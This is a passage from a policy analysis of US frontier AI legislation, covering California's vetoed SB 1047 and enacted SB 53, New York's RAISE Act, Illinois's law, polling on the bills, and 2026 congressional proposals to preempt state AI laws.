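Lofgren wrote that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes were already hurting people. Wiener answered that California's legislature usually handles such problems in separate bills. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto.

The evidence for catastrophic risk was thin in 2024, as Lofgren said. Anthropic predicted that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. Nine months later, it could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, and by 2026 it treated its leading models as having crossed its CB-1 threshold. The forecast has so far held up for models' capabilities but not for their actual misuse, since no AI-assisted attack has caused mass casualties.

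Supporters thought that waiting for a disaster would leave no time to act. The Assembly's committee quoted a warning from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that rules written after concrete harm would almost certainly come too late. Newsom agreed. Whether anyone knew enough to write good rules was a harder question, and it mattered because a bad rule can be difficult to repeal. To address this, Anthropic proposed requiring companies to have a safety process without dictating its contents, at least for the first two or three years.

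Lofgren also complained that companies would have to follow guidance that NIST, the federal standards agency, had not yet produced. *Setting the Record Straight*, from Wiener's campaign, called this false, saying that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had issued detailed guidance in July. That guidance was still a draft. The campaign was right that the current text did not contain the requirement, though the March version did.

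| Objection | Text it fitted | What replaced that text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must follow guidance that doesn't exist | March 2024: implement all applicable guidance | June: "consider" it |
| A small, efficient company could be covered | March: similar performance is enough | June: over $100 million of computing |
| Nobody can give assurance about others' fine-tuning | June: "reasonable assurance" | August: reasonable care |
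| A new agency would dictate safety practices | June: Frontier Model Division | August: no division; some powers pass to an existing agency |

Critics often repeated objections that legislators had already addressed. Brookings says opponents misdescribed several provisions, including the required level of confidence in safety, the meaning of perjury, the shutdown duty and the range of developers covered.

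### A job for Congress?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 almost entirely on the grounds that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a national security matter and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. It also argued that state regulators would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and push engineers out of California. It accepted state regulation of matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

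Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to who would enforce the safety protocols but did not argue that companies would be unable to follow them.

The threat that companies would leave was weak, since moving to Texas would not have helped a company that still sold to Californians. Researchers at leading AI companies told the Prospect that the idea was "complete nonsense".

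Lofgren and Eshoo's version of the argument deserves more respect, because they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override and thought this case was different. But the argument depended on Congress acting. Anthropic doubted Congress would act in time, and more than two years later Congress still has not. OpenAI also cited President Biden's executive order and AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. President Trump revoked the order five months after OpenAI's letter.

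Supporters, by contrast, saw the voluntary commitments as a reason to pass a law. If companies had already promised to test for dangerous abilities, requiring the tests would add little burden and would stop companies from quietly dropping them. Anthropic wrote that, as of August 2024, some companies had still not adopted a safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. This was perhaps the supporters' best argument, and SB 53 is largely based on it.

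### What did Californians think?

Each side commissioned polls, and the results ranged from 28 to 78 percent support.

In May 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Respondents heard that the bill would require safety tests, and that companies would have to add safeguards if an AI system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, but they heard nothing about costs or objections.

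CalChamber's August poll found the opposite. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told respondents that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California in five years. The next question described SB 1047 as a law that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and added that companies might leave the state. Penalties that large were possible, since a repeat violation could have cost at least $30 million. But they would have applied only to a company that had spent over $100 million on computing for one model, and most people wouldn't call that a small start-up. CalChamber told the Prospect that the question came directly from the bill. Wiener said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

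The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, included arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After critics questioned its polling, AIPI agreed on the wording of another poll with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models. AIPI published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

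| Poll in 2024 | Paid for or organised by | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | A sponsor of the bill | In favour only | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | CalChamber | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, September | A sponsor's affiliate | In favour only | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Both sides | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

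YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used almost the same description as the May poll and got almost the same result, though its sample seems to have been national. It then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no option to be unsure, and 80 percent chose signing.

The jointly worded poll, which is the best guide to public opinion, suggests that most Californians favoured the bill after hearing both cases, though their support wasn't very firm. When the pollsters named prominent supporters and opponents, only 48 percent sided with the supporters, while 33 percent sided with the opponents.

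The polls also had different results on whether California should act at all, but they could both be accurate, since a person can prefer a federal law and still want a state one if Congress doesn't act. CalChamber's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25 percent. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, and 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

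### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that they applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

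The first point is a sound criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a reason to cover more models, and the bill's other opponents wanted to cover fewer. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. A supermarket that used a covered model to suggest recipes would have had no duties under the bill. The developer's duties concerned catastrophic harm from the model as a whole, whatever customers did with it.

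When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom still rejected some of the industry's favourite arguments. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't, and that safety protocols "must be adopted". CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Economic Security California Action said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto forfeited the country's best opportunity for guardrails.

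### The experts' report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state write better rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

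The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes much of the experts' report. The experts advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. They mainly recommended transparency. They compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and hid it. They argued that AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models' risks, so the state should make them share what they find.

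They also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and protection for employees who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law. They emphasised independent evaluation and warned against relying on one threshold to determine coverage. They wanted the state to be able to change both the threshold values and the metrics used.

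### How SB 53 won over the governor

SB 53 originally covered only whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that SB 1047 had also included. The Senate approved that version 37 to 0. Wiener added the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports in July, after the experts' report came out, so the unanimous vote doesn't show whether senators supported those rules.

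SB 53 left out most of what developers had fought in SB 1047. It contained no ban on releasing dangerous models, no duty to take reasonable care and no shutdown requirement. It also dropped the requirement that cloud companies identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and keep their records for seven years. It mainly kept the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, along with the reporting rules and whistleblower protection. The July version still required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in the amendments of 5 September.

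Those amendments took the bill further from the experts' advice. They removed audits, the state's power to update the bill's coverage by regulation, and whistleblower protection for contractors, such as outside testers.

The September text of SB 53 also moved the bill further from Newsom's SB 1047 veto message by excluding some foundation models below the compute threshold that an earlier draft had covered. Newsom signed it even though it covers small, specialised models of the kind he had warned about no better than SB 1047 would have.

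Coverage was therefore probably not Newsom's main concern. It seems more likely that he signed SB 53 because it required much less of developers, it drew on a report he had commissioned, and its strongest opponents had already won many of the changes they wanted, although only he knows how he weighed these reasons.

### Who changed position

Among the AI companies, Anthropic's position changed the most. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic wanted them to remove the Frontier Model Division, the rules for cloud companies and mentions of perjury, and to limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. After getting roughly half of what it asked for, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It did not quite endorse SB 1047, but it supported SB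 53 outright.

In its 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so it also called for stronger incentives, such as liability or private regulators. This is a good criticism of SB 53, which has penalties for breaking a framework but hardly any for writing a weak one. But in 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and argued that without the bill, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work.

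CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association moved from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended". The number of organisations opposed outright fell from 19 to five, though the committee cautioned that some might not have updated their positions. OpenAI is not listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 53.

CalChamber's reasoning changed more than its position. In 2024 its coalition worried about SB 1047's effect on start-ups. In 2025 it complained that SB 53 regulated small developers too lightly, and quoted the experts' warning against thresholds based on company size. Both the experts and CalChamber cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. But DeepSeek's V3 was trained with well under a tenth of the threshold compute, so SB 53 would not cover it whatever the company's revenue. CalChamber also described the bill as covering only companies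 with at least $500 million in revenue, although smaller frontier developers have some duties too.

CalChamber misused the experts' report in another of its objections. It feared that hackers might steal the summaries of internal risk assessments that developers send to the state, and claimed that the experts had warned against "this level of disclosure". But the passage it quoted is about disclosing specific vulnerabilities to the public, and SB 53 keeps the summaries confidential. Theft is still a real risk, and the law requires the state to restrict access to the summaries.

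### The same bargain in New York

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed the original text in December after securing agreement on changes, and the amendments that followed removed the act's release ban, cut its penalties and aligned its definitions with California's.

The order of events probably helped the industry. SB 53 was already law when Hochul had to decide on the RAISE Act, so anyone who wanted a weaker bill could ask her to match an existing statute instead of defending a new compromise. In California, the committee's public analysis had listed the main concessions before the final votes, whereas Hochul obtained hers after both houses in New York had voted for the stronger bill.

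New York kept some provisions that California lacks, including a shorter normal deadline for reporting incidents, higher penalties for repeat violations and a state office that can write detailed rules. Wiener needed a second bill, a year later, to get his law past the governor. New York's legislators avoided a veto but still gave up their release ban.

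## Should a federal law replace the state laws?

New York's law now closely resembles California's, and Illinois copied most of both. Congress could set a minimum that states may exceed, or a single rule that replaces theirs. The Clean Air Act does both. It lets states set stricter limits for factories than the federal ones, but only California may write its own emission standards for new cars, with federal permission.

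The choice between replacing state laws and setting a federal minimum standard matters wherever a state is stricter. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would give developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A federal minimum would leave the 72-hour deadlines in place, whereas replacing them would give developers 12 more days.

### What the White House wants

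Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. A provision in their 2025 budget bill would have blocked most AI-specific state laws for ten years, and a later compromise cut that to five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force against state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome" and told the Commerce Department to list them, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried officials in California, which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any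 other state.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, though. To block one, the federal government has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI statute. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal attempt to do so since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

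In its March 2026 proposals to Congress, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states could keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The White House was less keen on replacing state duties with federal ones. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies.

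State legislators kept introducing AI bills, and by mid-June they had introduced more than in 2025. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of licensed verification organisations like those in the federal bills.

### Two ways to displace state law

*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would not let any state "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development means what a developer does to a model before making it available for use, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The clause has no size threshold, so it covers a small company's model as well as a frontier one. It exempts general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and rules on what happens once a model is available. The clause would expire after three years.

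The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. A state ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm applies to a product on the market, but it also controls development if a company can comply only by retraining its model.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to look at such effects, citing the Supreme Court case *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Court held that federal law displaced the sales ban too, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so it is uncertain whether courts would treat it the same way. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace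 Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace many states' rules on chatbots for children.

The FRONTIER Act has a much narrower clause. In the text from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk
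- outside audits and verification related to catastrophic risk, including any state licence or registration that a developer needs before training or releasing a model
- reports to government about safety incidents

States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on their own purchases of AI. Texas's ban would probably survive. States would lose less power, but they might never get it back because the clause has no expiry date.

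### What would happen to SB 53, RAISE and SB 315?

The sponsors' documents for both bills treat the three state laws as targets. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the June draft as "federalizing" them, meaning that their main duties would move into federal law. The same office's summary of the FRONTIER Act names all three as examples of what the Act's clause is "aimed at". The bills' wording is less clear, so the table gives the most natural reading of each clause. For the FRONTIER Act, it assumes that "new" obligations include those already in state law.

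| Duty in state law | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (all three) | Barred for decisions before release | Barred |
| Follow the framework (all three) | Barred before release, perhaps not after | Probably barred, though following a framework isn't disclosure |
| Publish a report on each new model (all three) | Uncertain, because the duty arises on release | Barred |
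| Report safety incidents (all three) | Barred before release, probably not after | Barred |
| Hire an outside auditor (Illinois) | Mostly barred | Barred |
| File ownership details (New York, Illinois) | Uncertain | Barred if it counts as a registration related to catastrophic risk |
| Protect whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Probably survives | Survives |

The meaning of "new" could decide whether all three state laws survive. If it means "later than the federal act", SB 53 would stay in force, but states couldn't add to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws". If "new" instead means "beyond what federal law requires", New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, because the federal deadline is the same. The sponsors' summary favours displacing the existing laws,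 but it isn't part of the statute. Congress could settle the matter by naming the three laws in the bill.

Oddly, the FRONTIER Act would stop New York from requiring a company to publish its test results, but would arguably let the state restore the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that it dropped in March 2026, since the ban does not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The June draft would probably block the ban, because it treats deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as part of development.

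The FRONTIER Act also leaves unclear whether states could regulate dangerous models below its compute threshold. Its preemption clause refers to AI models in general, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier* model. A state could therefore argue that the clause doesn't apply to smaller models. If a court disagreed, nobody could require the developers of those models to disclose catastrophic risks, because the federal duties don't cover smaller models and the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it.

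The FRONTIER Act could also leave gaps because its preemption clause can take effect before the federal rules meant to replace the state ones. Officials could easily miss the 180-day deadline for the minimum framework requirements. Congress could avoid these gaps by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal rule takes effect.

Under the June draft, a gap in regulation could open when the bar on state laws ends. If Congress passed the draft on 1 March 2027, the bar would last until 1 March 2030. The federal duties on transparency and auditing would expire the same day, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. State laws that had not been repealed would presumably become enforceable again, so Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, would start two years late. Trahan's office defends the expiry date as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. The date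 would also give supporters of preemption a reason to negotiate, because preemption would end if Congress did nothing.

### How different are the state laws?

The sponsors' main argument for displacing state laws is that companies face a patchwork of differing rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, lists preventing such a patchwork as a purpose of the bill. So far, the three frontier laws differ only slightly.

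| | California | New York | Illinois | What a large developer covered by all three must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Make one calculation |
| Framework and model reports | Required | Required | Required | Write one set of documents |
| Normal incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Send one report to three offices within 72 hours |
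| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Hire an auditor |
| Ownership filing | None | Required | Required | File twice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | Not applicable |

No row contains conflicting rules, so a developer can comply in every state by following the strictest rule in each row. The extra work is mostly forms and the Illinois audit. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford the forms. The audit costs more, but both federal bills would require one anyway. Bullock calls the three laws' transparency provisions substantially identical, and IAPP's *A View from DC* found the federal draft's scope remarkably similar to theirs.

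The differences between state laws may grow. New York's new office can write detailed rules, and three attorneys general could interpret the same vague phrase differently. A fourth state might require its own licensed auditors, forcing a developer to pay for two audits of the same framework. This is a fair argument for Congress to act before costs build up, but it depends on a forecast, and so far state legislators have mostly copied one another.

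The patchwork is much more visible in AI law as a whole. Colorado regulates automated decisions, California requires summaries of training data, and Idaho has a law on chatbot safety, so a start-up selling in all three states faces three different kinds of rules. The FRONTIER Act would do little to help it, because the bill keeps most of those laws in place. The June draft would override more of them without imposing equivalent federal duties. For instance, it would replace California's watermarking mandate with voluntary federal standards.

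### Are federal officials better placed?

Bullock makes a stronger argument for federal law, based on expertise. He reasons that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within ten years, the federal government will have to handle it, because states lack the staff and the constitutional role. He says federal agencies should start building the necessary skills now, because they can't acquire them in days or months. Trahan's office says the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, compared with its current $15 million.

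Bullock also points out weaknesses in the state laws that a federal regulator could correct. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in little detail, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois gives no agency express power to write detailed rules for its audits, so he expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both frameworks and audits.

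These are good reasons to have a federal law, but they don't require Congress to displace the state ones. A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would create the same agency, with the same budget and powers. Those powers also help only if the agency uses them. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If he allowed weak minimum standards under a law that displaced state laws, no state could make up for them.

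The sponsors argued in a joint article, quoted by DLA Piper, that AI's risks cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". For frontier models, protection depends less on location than this suggests. If California's law leads a company to find and fix a dangerous ability, people in Texas are safer too. This does raise a question of fairness, since Texans had no vote on California's law. But Congress can set a national minimum at any time, and the states it would overrule have so far mainly asked companies to publish documents and report incidents.

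### What would states lose?

The federal bills borrow heavily from state laws. If Congress had displaced state laws in 2025, Illinois could not have adopted its audit requirement, and the federal drafters would have had no American statute to copy. States can also correct mistakes faster. New York rewrote its law within three months of the governor signing it, while Congress has not yet passed one.

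Safety and consumer groups objected to the June draft mainly for this reason. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a maximum, Roll Call reported. His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that big technology companies were celebrating. The House Democrats' own AI commission opposed it within hours.

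Trahan's office answered that states would still help enforce the federal rules, so the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". State attorneys general could sue under either bill, but the federal Attorney General could take over. Once he sued over a violation, no state could bring a new case about it against the same company, and any existing state case would pause until his ended. The state case would resume only if a court dismissed his without a binding decision on the merits. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it and agree to a small penalty, which would probably end the state's case. A judge might refuse to approve a plainly collusive settlement, but the state would still have lost control of the case.

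### Good safety rules, harmful preemption

Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He is less concerned about the state laws it would remove than about those it would prevent states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expects models to be more dangerous and voters more worried. Because state laws have proved much easier to pass than federal ones, he fears that Congress would lock in the rules of 2026 and then fail to update them.

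The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, though three years is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Bullock also thinks it makes little political sense for a bill with no child-safety provisions to displace popular child-safety laws.

Bullock doesn't want Congress to wait, however. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no proper procedure for contesting the decision. Bullock expects more cases like this unless Congress passes a statute.

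He prefers "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports only where it enacts strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause comes close to this. According to Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed its preemption.

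Developers have generally preferred federal rules. OpenAI made that its main argument against SB 1047 in 2024, and the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, so a developer can want one national rule and still support state rules in the meantime.

### After the midterms

By December 2026 the leading federal proposals had moved towards a minimum standard that leaves stronger state laws in place. Trahan may have lost her most important Republican partner over this change. Obernolte, who had long campaigned for preemption, has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

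According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 7 December 2026), Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. The article suggests that the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump can veto any bill, and his administration has asked for preemption since 2025, so supporters of a federal law may have to offer some preemption. States would lose the least authority under a narrow clause that has an expiry date and takes effect only once the federal rules do.

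If Congress sets a minimum standard instead of replacing the state laws, developers will have to deal with both federal and state offices. California's SB 53 already provides a way to reduce the duplication. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then meet the state requirement by complying with the federal rule.
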